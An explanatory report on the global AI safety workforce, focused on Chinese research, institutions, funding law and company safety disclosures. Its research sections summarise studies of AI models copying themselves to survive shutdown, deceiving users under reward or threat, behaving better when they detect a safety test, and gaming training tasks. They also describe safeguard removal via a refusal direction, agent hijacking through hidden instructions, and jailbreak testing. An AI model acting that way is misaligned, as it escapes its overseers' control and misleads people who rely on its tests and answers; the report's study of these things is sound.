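A fellowship in Tokyo would need senior researchers to supervise the fellows, and senior researchers are the field's greatest shortage. Hiring managers who lack them choose juniors who need little supervision, and existing supervisors stay where most of the fellows are. This worsens the shortage in places that already have few senior researchers.

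Safety hubs make hiring easier still. Over lunch at Constellation in Berkeley or LISA in London, a researcher whose grant is ending can hear about a vacancy on a team that already knows how she works. For people who run programmes or organisations rather than do research, personal contacts may be the best way in, because there are few fellowships for them and employers want staff who know the field well.

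People also take their contacts with them when they change employers, which gives new organisations a reason to open near existing ones. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, whose $160 million grant therefore went to someone funders already knew well.

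Government spending can interrupt this, as it did in Brussels. The AI Security Institute is a less clear example, because Britain could hire from DeepMind, which was already in London. A government that sets up an institute in a city with no safety researchers has to train them, recruit them from elsewhere or redefine the work so that people with other skills can do it.

### An applicant from Tokyo or Beijing

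A machine-learning engineer in Tokyo who reads English easily and has written one small paper about supervising AI models can apply to a fellowship in Berkeley through the same online form as everyone else. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications, so reviewers can spend only a little time on each, and a reference from a researcher they know could easily decide the outcome. The engineer in Tokyo is less likely to have such a reference than a student at Stanford.

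If she gets in, she has to leave her job in Tokyo for several months without knowing whether she will find another afterwards, and the programme has to find a suitable visa. An American in San Francisco takes the same career risk but can keep his flat and needs no visa.

In Berkeley she gets a supervisor, a second paper and a reference that employers recognise. The reference is probably more useful to her than the paper, which she could have written at home with a downloaded model. A supervisor who has watched her work for three months can tell employers things that the paper doesn't show, such as whether she notices her own mistakes.

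Junior applicants who need a visa will face plenty of competition. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the total number of full-time safety staff counted in 2025. The 80,000 Hours board listed about 1,260 AI-related jobs in 2024, across all levels and professions. Not every fellow wants a job straight away, and the board misses many vacancies, but there are clearly more juniors than junior posts, so employers can choose people who don't need a visa.

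Visas for foreign researchers who want to work in the United States can be expensive as well as slow. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for twelve months, on new applications for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, where the worker was still abroad. Anthropic could easily pay that, but a non-profit with six staff would do so only for a candidate it wanted very much. The fee therefore pushes foreign researchers towards the big developers and away from the independent groups that check them.

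London has other obstacles. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a vacancy notice from August 2026, requires a security clearance for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, so her Japanese passport need not rule her out, but where she lives might. A British engineer who had spent the last three years in Tokyo could also have trouble getting clearance. The institute lets staff work in several other British cities, and occasionally from abroad, but somebody who lives in Japan could not do this job.

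Policy work is even more restrictive. Someone who wants to influence American policy usually has to live in or near Washington, and some government posts require citizenship. She would have an advantage in Tokyo, because few of the people she met in Berkeley could read a Japanese ministry's draft guidelines or talk to its officials.

An applicant from Beijing with the same record would face all of this and closer scrutiny. In May 2020 Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, the US government's term for using civilian research for military ends. The order could exclude someone because of where he took his degree, whatever he planned to study. Employers have security concerns too. The AI Security Institute gives staff access to unreleased models and works with Britain's national security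 agencies. A developer may be reluctant to give a recent arrival from Beijing access to its model weights while American and Chinese companies compete so closely.

It is much harder to say how many Chinese applicants these rules and worries turn away. Fellowships and employers don't seem to publish how many candidates they lose to visa problems or security checks, and people who expect a refusal may never apply. The restrictions also differ in strength. Many of these people could still publish with Western colleagues while living in Beijing, even if they could never work at an American developer.

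Either applicant could go home after the fellowship and look for a grant. Location would matter less for them than it did for Möhn, because they would have a supervisor who could vouch for them. It would still affect their work, because they would again have few colleagues nearby, and their next grant, because the people deciding on it would see less of them each year.

### Researchers who have left

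The 2025 count records where safety researchers work but not where they come from, so it does not show whether a country with few researchers trains too few or loses them to emigration. If Japan had 20 full-time safety researchers and had only trained 20, more courses and doctoral places would be a sensible remedy. If it had trained 100 and 80 of them were in London and California, more courses would mainly supply more staff there, and Japan would do better to pay salaries at home.

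China has lost some people in this way. Two of the American groups on the technical list are led by professors who took their first degrees in China: Dawn Song at Berkeley, who studied at Tsinghua, and Sharon Li at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong. By the list's estimates, their groups have 15 people, compared with ten in Yang's group at Peking University. This comparison exaggerates the loss because the list misses many groups in China. In a related case, the Chinese company ByteDance itself placed safety research jobs in the United States.

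Some of these researchers may also not have worked on AI safety if they had stayed in China. Song moved to the United States long before AI safety was a field, and many students who emigrate choose their subject after they arrive. If Li had stayed in Shanghai, she might have worked on something else. Emigration can therefore reduce the number of Chinese researchers in China while increasing the number of safety researchers worldwide.

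In Japan, the known cases point more to a lack of paid posts than to emigration. The dozen or so independent researchers who ran out of money there left the field, as Möhn did, so no country's count includes them. A survey of Japan's current safety staff would therefore miss researchers who were interested in the work but had no way to be employed in it.

Some of those who leave come back. Yang earned his doctorate at University College London and taught at King's College London before joining Peking University, where he now trains alignment researchers. Möhn's advisers seem to have hoped for roughly this kind of return, and it worked for Yang because Peking University had a job for him.

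## Safety research in Chinese universities and state laboratories

Concordia AI's 2026 report lists 28 key AI safety research groups in China, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institution, co-authored about one paper in ten. Two years earlier, Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* listed 11 key groups. Concordia decides which groups count as key, so part of the increase may come from looser criteria, but the increase is consistent with the growth in papers over the same period.

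*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), an April 2023 LessWrong post by a pseudonymous observer in China, reported that only one group in the country was doing technical alignment work. Its founder was paying for everything himself because he had been unable to navigate the Western non-profit funding system. The group replied that it was using mathematical logic to study what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes, and that lack of money was slowing it down. The post identified only one significant safety organisation, Anyuan (Concordia's Chinese name), which was working purely on field-building.

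The follow-up post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety. Most were foreigners, and most belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of the field's early staff and donors in the West also came from it. The post called effective altruism a toxic brand in China and recommended that safety researchers there distance themselves from it.

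The April post describes China's independent AI safety community much better than it describes the country as a whole. One reader complained that it offered almost no evidence. Lao Mein had looked through Chinese effective altruist and AI safety forums, where most posts were in English. A professor in Shanghai had no particular reason to post there, but by Concordia's count, Chinese researchers were already publishing at least a couple of frontier safety papers a month in 2023.

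Lao Mein also warned that five years of field-building in China had produced no field, and that the next five would produce none if nothing changed. That forecast proved wrong within about three years. But Lao Mein had also reported that colleagues found the subject interesting and said they would consider switching to it if a company paid well. Universities have since funded a good deal of safety research, though independent researchers in China still have very little money.

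### Self-replication, deception and safety circuits

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. Earlier that year, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had agreed that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and help. The Fudan team tested whether existing systems could do this. It gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, the software they needed to run commands on a computer, and told each to make a copy of itself. Llama got a separate, working copy running on the machine in 50 per cent of trials, and Qwen did so in 90 per cent.

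The team also showed that the models could copy themselves to survive a shutdown and set up chains in which each copy made another. OpenAI and Google had given their own flagship models the lowest rating for self-replication risk. The Fudan researchers wrote that they had followed the American companies' methods and found the ability in weaker models.

The Fudan study is good evidence that copying was already easy for AI models in 2024, but it shows less than its title suggests. The weights were already on the machine, and the models were following instructions. A system trying to escape from its developer would have to get its weights out of a protected network, obtain computing power elsewhere and keep running while people searched for it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested such steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025) and found that the models of the time could do many of them but struggled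 to pass cloud providers' identity checks or set up copies that would last. Chinese researchers have since tried to quantify the self-replication risk of AI agents, in work covered by Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #23*.

*DeceptionBench*, which Yao Huang and colleagues published in October 2025, deals with lying in more ordinary situations. It contains 150 scenarios and more than 1,000 test items from economics, healthcare, education, social life and entertainment. Some test whether a model deceives people for its own advantage, and others test whether it tells users what they want to hear. The researchers ran neutral versions of the scenarios, versions with a reward on offer and versions with threats, and let some conversations continue over several turns. Models deceived more when they were offered rewards or put under pressure.

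Cognitive Revolution, the podcast on which Nathan Labenz described his trip to China, compares this work with research on deception by Apollo Research in London. Apollo is best known for experiments in which a model has a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes and a chance to pursue it secretly. *DeceptionBench* covers many more everyday settings but is less relevant to loss of control, since most of its scenarios involve deceiving a customer or a patient rather than the developer. Its scenarios also invite role-play. A model told it will earn a bonus for a sale may write a dishonest sales pitch because the story seems to call for one, which would be poor evidence of what it would do as a real sales agent.

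Another Fudan paper, *Evaluation Faking* (2025), found that models sometimes notice that they are taking a safety test and behave better as a result. If this is common, a good score on a published safety benchmark from any country is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Concordia's 2024 report identified interpretability as a weak area of Chinese safety research, and Chinese groups have been doing more of it since. *SafeSeek* (March 2026) looks for safety circuits, the parts of a language model that produce safe behaviour such as refusing a dangerous request. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling it. If the model still refuses just as often, they have probably found the wrong parts. A circuit that explains refusals on one set of prompts may explain little on another, and *SafeSeek* aims for a method that works more generally.

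Western researchers had already found something similar on a coarser scale. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from an open-weight chat model's internal activity stopped it from refusing most harmful requests. People soon used the technique to strip the safeguards from downloaded models. Research on safety circuits carries the same risk, since a precise map of the parts that produce refusals would help someone remove them. This risk matters more in China than in the United States because the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight.

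*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, also from March 2026, starts from the gap between how well a model behaves outwardly and what it represents internally. Labenz saw the influence of LessWrong in this, and found close Western counterparts for most of the Chinese papers he discussed. At an event linked to Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, he saw a talk on confining hazardous knowledge to certain "experts", the specialised sections of a large model, so that an operator could switch them off or remove them. The American company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a similar idea the same month. Cognitive Revolution searched in both languages for a paper behind the Chinese talk and found none.

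The resemblance to Western work makes it hard to argue that Chinese researchers ignore the problems that worry safety researchers in Berkeley. We can infer less from it about what one more Chinese researcher would add. A second benchmark for deception adds less than the first, unless it tests something new or checks a result that people doubt. But Chinese groups can more easily test Chinese models in Chinese, and Chinese officials will probably find an independent result from Shanghai more persuasive than one from San Francisco. Some Chinese work also has a different emphasis. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) and *STRONG-VLA* (2026) deal with attacks on the models that control robots, and with defences against them.

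### Shanghai AI Lab and the 45-degree line

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes Shanghai AI Lab's main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs. Although the lab was not set up to do safety research, it runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing AI models that includes some safety benchmarks. It also helped create SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models will help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, among other harms.

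The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, introduced the "45-degree line" in a speech at the World AI Conference in 2024. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, AI development should follow this line, so that any gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. People in Chinese AI safety circles now discuss the subject mainly in these terms. Labenz judged that Chinese AI was visibly below the line in 2026, and found that people in the field there did not much dispute it.

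The 45-degree line is mathematically arbitrary because capability and safety have no common unit. Doubling the scale on the safety axis makes the line steeper without making any model safer. The principle is more useful as a statement of priorities, and a fairly moderate one. Under it, developers can keep making models more capable as long as safety keeps up, and the principle alone does not specify whether they should stop when safety falls behind. That probably helps explain how the head of a laboratory devoted to AI progress could promote it.

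Zhou is also the last author of *R²AI* (2025), on making AI systems resistant and resilient as the world changes. The paper cites the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda, a mostly Western programme under which developers would give mathematical guarantees about what a system will do. In March 2026 Zhou became chair of a new AI safety working group at TC260, the main Chinese body for AI safety standards, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26*.

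The appointment gives safety researchers a direct way to influence national standards, which few of their Western colleagues have. It also puts a man whose lab exists to advance Chinese AI in charge of drafting the rules for it. The group's vice-chairs include people from the national cybersecurity emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so its work is likely to cover both meanings of *anquan*, safety and security. Researchers who want the group to work on loss of control will have to compete for its time with colleagues whose employers care more about hacking and public order.

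### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, credits a small circle of well-connected experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years and saw an opening when Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023.

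Andrew Yao, who heads Tsinghua University's College of AI, has been the bluntest of them. In Shanghai in 2024, he said of machines far more powerful than people, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, chaired the government committee behind 2021 ethical norms that called for AI always to remain under human control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks and runs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, seems closely connected to the association and announced its launch in a newspaper article, though she does not appear on its website.

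For much of 2024 it was unclear who would represent China. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward, and several purported websites of a Chinese AI safety institute appeared. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a China AI Development and Safety Research Network. The association eventually took a Chinese name with the same literal meaning, though its English name puts safety first.

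The association avoided choosing among the contenders by including most of them. Its members are existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research organisations under the industry ministry. One of the latter two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little history in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for industrial development against the safety camp.

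CnAISDA's main purpose is to represent China in discussions abroad and to advise the government. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues at Carnegie saw few signs that it would test frontier models itself, as the British institute does, though several of its members already ran their own tests. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claimed to have the government's support, but its exact relationship to the state was unclear. The researchers thought the government backed it mainly because China wanted a part in global discussions of AI, and secondarily because of worry about catastrophic risk.

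The association matters less to job seekers than its name suggests, because it is a network of existing institutions. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Someone who wants to join CnAISDA's work would normally apply to one of its members, whereas Britain's institute hires its own researchers. CnAISDA may create jobs indirectly by giving its members more influence when they ask for money. The same people also meet repeatedly at events. Zhou and Xue both spoke at the safety forum that Concordia AI organised at the 2026 World AI Conference, as did Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report.

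### A safety hub at Tsinghua

Yao's college also has a safety hub, which opened in Beijing in July 2026, a couple of days before the World AI Conference. Labenz attended the launch, where several speakers said they wanted the hub to become like Constellation and LISA. They had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and hoped to join the best of them by sending students abroad and hosting researchers from other countries. A European professor who is moving to Beijing sits on the founding board. Presenters cited Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, as sources of earlier work or inspiration.

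Cognitive Revolution could find no English-language coverage of the opening, only Tsinghua's own announcement in Chinese. Western estimates of how much safety work China does are therefore likely to be out of date as well as too low, and an English-speaking donor might not learn that a new Chinese group exists. American discussion of AI safety reaches China much more easily. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads it every day and reports on it to staff.

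The hub responds to a complaint from people in the field. *dorms for ai safety*, a forum post by someone who divides their time between London and Beijing, laments that China has no central place where safety people gather. The post acknowledges Concordia and Zeng's institute in Beijing, but says people don't seem to be flocking to them, perhaps because they are so new.

Copying Constellation may be difficult even with Tsinghua's resources. Constellation helps people find their next job because several employers share the building, and Beijing has few independent safety organisations that could do the same. At first the hub's users will probably be mostly professors, students and visitors, who already belong to an institution. The hub could still improve their research, and a student who meets a visiting researcher from London will find it easier to get a reference. It will do less for people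 without an institution unless it also pays them.

### Charity law and foreign money

According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argued in a 5 October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, that China has little philanthropy for independent safety research and few established full-time roles, and that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Corvino, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment and former ChinaTalk analyst, blamed China's system of charitable funding and its rules for non-profits, which together favor work inside established institutions.

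The Overseas NGO Law governs what foreign non-profits may do in mainland China. To run or finance activities there, a foreign foundation must either register an office or file a temporary project with the authorities through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must keep separate accounts for it.

A California foundation that wanted to pay an engineer in Chengdu for six months of work on model deception would have to open an office in China, which makes no sense for one small grant, or find a Chinese organisation to file the paperwork, receive the money and answer to the authorities for what she does with it. If she worked in Berkeley, the foundation could send her the money within weeks. Chinese universities and established institutes are best equipped to handle such a grant, but they have little reason to take responsibility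 for a stranger. The founder whom Lao Mein described in 2023 had trouble with the Western side of the process before Chinese law became an issue.

The law is less strict for universities, because other state rules cover cooperation between a foreign university or scientific institute and a Chinese one. A professor at Tsinghua can therefore write a paper with colleagues in London far more easily than an independent researcher can take a grant from a London charity. Foreign support for Chinese safety research will tend to go to people who already have academic posts, even if donors would prefer to support outsiders.

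Funding from inside China has its own constraints. The modern charitable sector is young. According to Corvino, it expanded after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and the Charity Law dates from 2016. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This does not forbid funding research on loss of control, a risk that Party leaders now discuss themselves. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for faster improvement in safeguards against it. But a wealthy donor might hesitate to support a group whose research could lead to criticism of state policy, or of a company that officials regard as a national champion.

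Culture may be an obstacle too, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the comments on the 2023 post, Lao Mein wrote that people in China look down on volunteering and giving to charity as naive. Another commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, knew many young Chinese people who cared about altruism. That commenter had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview on AI safety, which drew more than 100,000 views and only positive comments. People in China do give money away, but it is unclear whether any of it reaches safety researchers.

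National donation statistics don't show how much Chinese donors give to AI safety research. *Giving China 2024*, which Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy produced with Yishan Data, estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023. Companies gave 77 per cent of this and individuals 22 per cent. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, about $2 billion, but the report does not break that down by field. If a thousandth of it went to AI safety, it would pay 36 researchers 400,000 yuan each for a year.

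The figures also exclude the government research grants and university salaries that pay for most academic work, so they do not show how much China spends on safety research in total. The high share of donations that comes from companies is a better guide to the prospects of independent groups. A company that donates to science can choose a famous university and get publicity and useful contacts in return. It is harder to see what it would gain from funding an unknown group that might later criticise its products.

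*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) describes a plan by one of China's larger safety communities to sell services as an alternative to asking for donations. The group wants to place staff inside Chinese AI developers to find and repair faulty training tasks, which a model can pass by cheating. Its courses already attract employees of these companies, and it says several of the companies have expressed direct interest. Faulty tasks waste a developer's computing power, so a company might pay for the repairs even if it cared little about safety. Such a company would have much less reason to pay for research on whether its next model might resist shutdown.

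In the post, published in English on LessWrong in November 2026, the group asked for donations, investment and research partners. More than three years after Lao Mein's report, a Chinese safety group without an institution behind it was still seeking money from Western readers.

### What a university post offers and what it costs

A professor with a permanent post can spend several years on one problem without having to find another grant to live on, which Möhn and the independent researchers in Tokyo could not do. University groups also have students, and a department may already own the computers they need. Professors' prestige also helps them influence policy. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, so a Tsinghua professor worried about loss of control over AI is more likely to be heard than a non-profit.

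University jobs are less stable than they seem for people at the start of their careers. Many leading Chinese universities give new lecturers a fixed number of years to earn a permanent post and dismiss those who fail. They therefore need papers that reviewers will accept quickly. A benchmark with a thousand test items is a fairly low-risk project, because it will produce a result whatever the models do. Two years of work on a theory of how AI goals change might produce nothing to publish. Young academics in the United States face much the same pressure, but some can leave for a non-profit that will pay for the riskier project.

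Much of the Western field began outside universities, when a few people with unfashionable ideas persuaded a wealthy patron to support them for years. Labenz considers this an American strength and found no equivalent in China, where researchers have institutional careers to think about. He asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. He also hadn't read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario of how AI might develop, because it was "too political".

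Chinese universities face political limits, although one conversation is weak evidence of a restriction and many American computer science professors would give the same answers. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities follow national aims. Those aims currently leave plenty of room for technical work on loss of control, but arguing that China should stop training larger models, or that a state agency's use of AI is itself a danger, would be much riskier for a researcher's career. Paper counts don't measure how often people in Chinese universities avoid such questions.

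Other questions go unstudied because researchers lack the training for them. Labenz repeatedly asked whether Chinese researchers were trying to base an AI's character on Confucian thought, much as Anthropic has written a constitution describing the character it wants for Claude. He found no one who was. One professor told him that they were all engineers and had never studied philosophy. Most of the Chinese researchers he met wanted AI systems that follow clear rules and accept correction, and few were interested in giving them a character of their own. A small foundation could probably start research on this subject by paying a few philosophers.

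The shortage of jobs outside universities also limits what university training can achieve. If each of the 20 university groups produced two PhD graduates a year, 40 people would be looking for work every year. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers have only five to ten people each working on alignment and harm reduction, so those teams could not keep hiring many of these graduates for long. Some will find academic posts and some will go abroad, if they can get visas. The others will probably leave safety research for jobs making models more capable, where Chinese companies are hiring.

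## What Chinese AI companies do about safety and what they publish

Chinese developers have few people working on safety, and until recently they published very little about how they test their models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, 31 of the models had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result for the specific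 model.

A model may have been tested even if its result is missing. The companies may have tested privately, since they need official approval before they can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. A state body has also tested some of their models, but it published most of the results without naming the model, so SemiAnalysis could not have matched those results to releases.

Private tests are of little use to someone who downloads the weights, though, because that person cannot tell whether the model passed, failed or was never tested. Companies also like to advertise good results, so five years of publishing almost no results is some evidence that the testing was limited.

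The 3.6 per cent figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The 857 releases average 95 per company, and no company builds that many flagship models in under six years, so the total must include many smaller versions and updates. A developer that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a safety report on only the largest scores one in eight, even though it tested the version most likely to be dangerous. If only 100 of the 857 were major new models, and all 31 results belonged to them, their rate would be 31 per cent. But at most nine of those 100 would have had a result by launch day, which is still poor.

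No comparable count of American releases seems to exist. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covers companies rather than individual releases. The institute concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and that the rest of the industry was far behind on basic transparency. American companies have published reports late too. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a system card and published one in August. A count that included every small model from Google, Meta and Microsoft would come out well below 100 per cent, but probably still well above 3.6 per cent, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with nearly every major model.

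Cognitive Revolution gives a more favorable figure for China from July 2026, when five of ten companies had published safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because a company counts among the five after publishing one evaluation, even if it then launches twenty more models without another.

### Promises since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries, including Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the World AI Conference of July 2025, reported that none of the Chinese signatories had done so and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. A year later, Labenz said the Chinese frameworks were still missing.

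In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also made domestic safety commitments, released by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. According to AI Frontiers, the text closely followed the Seoul commitments. CnAISDA reissued the domestic commitments in July 2025 with slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation, this time without DeepSeek. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, 13 companies signed another set of commitments in February 2026 on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

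The companies have had a Chinese example to follow since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of how various Chinese and foreign models measured up to it. The lab used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Western promises have not been very binding either. Anthropic removed from its safety policy the firm commitments to take particular steps if its models reached particular levels of danger. Labenz compared this change to the Chinese failure. But because Anthropic had published its policy, outsiders could see the change and criticize it. When a company never publishes a framework, critics have nothing to compare its conduct with.

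### The changes of autumn 2026

Several Chinese companies began to disclose more, or to restrict their models, within a few weeks of each other in late 2026. Tencent went furthest in disclosure. On 4 November it launched its Hy4 model and promised to release the weights and system card in the coming days (Tencent, 2026). It named cybersecurity and biological safety as the focus. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company had limited the cybersecurity material in the training data to make misuse harder.

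Tencent released the weights and the card together on 20 November, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, *腾讯混元开源Hy4*, 2026). The card describes Tencent's test methods, the results and the known risks. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that the 81-page card was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include evaluations of frontier risks by independent outsiders (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). People had been able to use the model for 16 days before the card came out, so whether a count like SemiAnalysis's would treat the card as late depends on whether it used the launch date or the date the weights were released.

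Tencent also released Hy4's base model, the version from before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who starts from this version has few refusals to get around, so what Tencent left out of the training data matters more than the finished chatbot's refusal training. A skilled user could still put some of the missing material back with further training.

DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, according to Thorbecke. Chinese companies had most often left out this subject, which is loss of control in the narrow sense. On 3 December DeepSeek also published a summary of its risk management policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Before releasing a model, DeepSeek will place it in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. Yicai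 Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | A pass in the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
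| L3 | Level with or above the closed frontier | Evidence of a sufficient margin of safety, internal written records, and approval by the committee |

The tiers compare a model with its competitors, so a competitor's release can change a model's tier. If Moonshot released a stronger open-weight model next spring, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 this winter could become L1. DeepSeek presumably reasons that a model adds little danger if anyone can already download a stronger one. That is sensible for one company acting alone, but if every developer adopted the rule, one careless release would relax the requirements for all the others.

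The ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. In a Chinese-language article for the same news group, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) questioned whether AI companies would keep to their own rules when safety conflicted with profit. That doubt applies to DeepSeek's policy, since most of the people who can stop a release work for the company.

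Under the policy, DeepSeek will test models intended for open release without the filters that chatbot developers can use to monitor conversations and cut them off, 刘 reported. People who download the weights don't get those filters, so this part of the policy is better than much of what came before it. The policy also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, so a model that can deceive people isn't necessarily counted as inclined to do so.

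Other companies took smaller steps. According to Thorbecke, Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba may have done the latter partly to make money from it. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. A staged release lets a developer stop if early users find something alarming.

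Outsiders would like more than a review because of Zhipu's earlier record. Zhipu had published no results on how well its previous model, GLM-5.2, resisted agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and takes over an AI agent that reads it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the model for this.

ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, according to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology. The department grew out of a data team set up in 2023, and its known tasks are finding and cleaning training data, generating artificial data, setting standards and checking quality. Removing dangerous material from training data can make a model safer, as Tencent assumes in its approach to Hy4, but none of these tasks is a test for deception or loss of control. The department's name is therefore a misleading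 measure of its safety work. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee livestreaming and platform responsibility at TikTok, which suggests that the safety part may lean towards harmful content, one meaning of *anquan*.

Counting the whole department as AI safety staff would greatly overstate ByteDance's effort. It would also mislead job seekers, because most of the department's vacancies would probably be for data work. The new system cards and outside assessments are more promising sources of safety jobs. Companies need people to write an 81-page document and run the tests behind it, and those that commission outside testers create paid work beyond their own staff, which Chinese safety researchers without a university post badly need.

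### How well the safeguards work

There is decent evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, which is a separate question from whether their developers publish test results. Labenz, who wanted to show that China takes safety seriously, conceded this at the outset. Concordia runs a public risk monitor that plots 47 frontier models by capability and safety across five domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. According to Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both measures.

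Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, ranked models in a similar order after studying how hard it is to get round their safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. NIST, the American standards agency, also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary announced that finding as proof that American AI dominates. A sceptic could therefore dismiss it as salesmanship more easily than the scores from Concordia, which is based in Beijing and publishes them in Chinese as well as English.

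*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request made openly, but its safeguards failed almost completely when the testers tried to get around them. A developer that tested only open requests could truthfully publish a perfect score. Readers can therefore learn little from the existence or length of a system card unless they know how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards.

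Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead. This is plausible. Suppose four American companies score 90, 90, 60 and 60 for safety, while four Chinese companies score 50 each. The American average is 25 points higher, but only 10 points higher without the top two companies.

Gleave's ranking supports the claim that the gap is smaller, but not that it disappears, since he still found Gemini and Grok harder to break than the Chinese models. The staffing figures also suggest a smaller gap, since xAI reportedly has fewer safety staff than one of the main Chinese developers. His argument is a good one against the idea that Chinese companies are unusually careless, because an ordinary American developer may not be much more careful.

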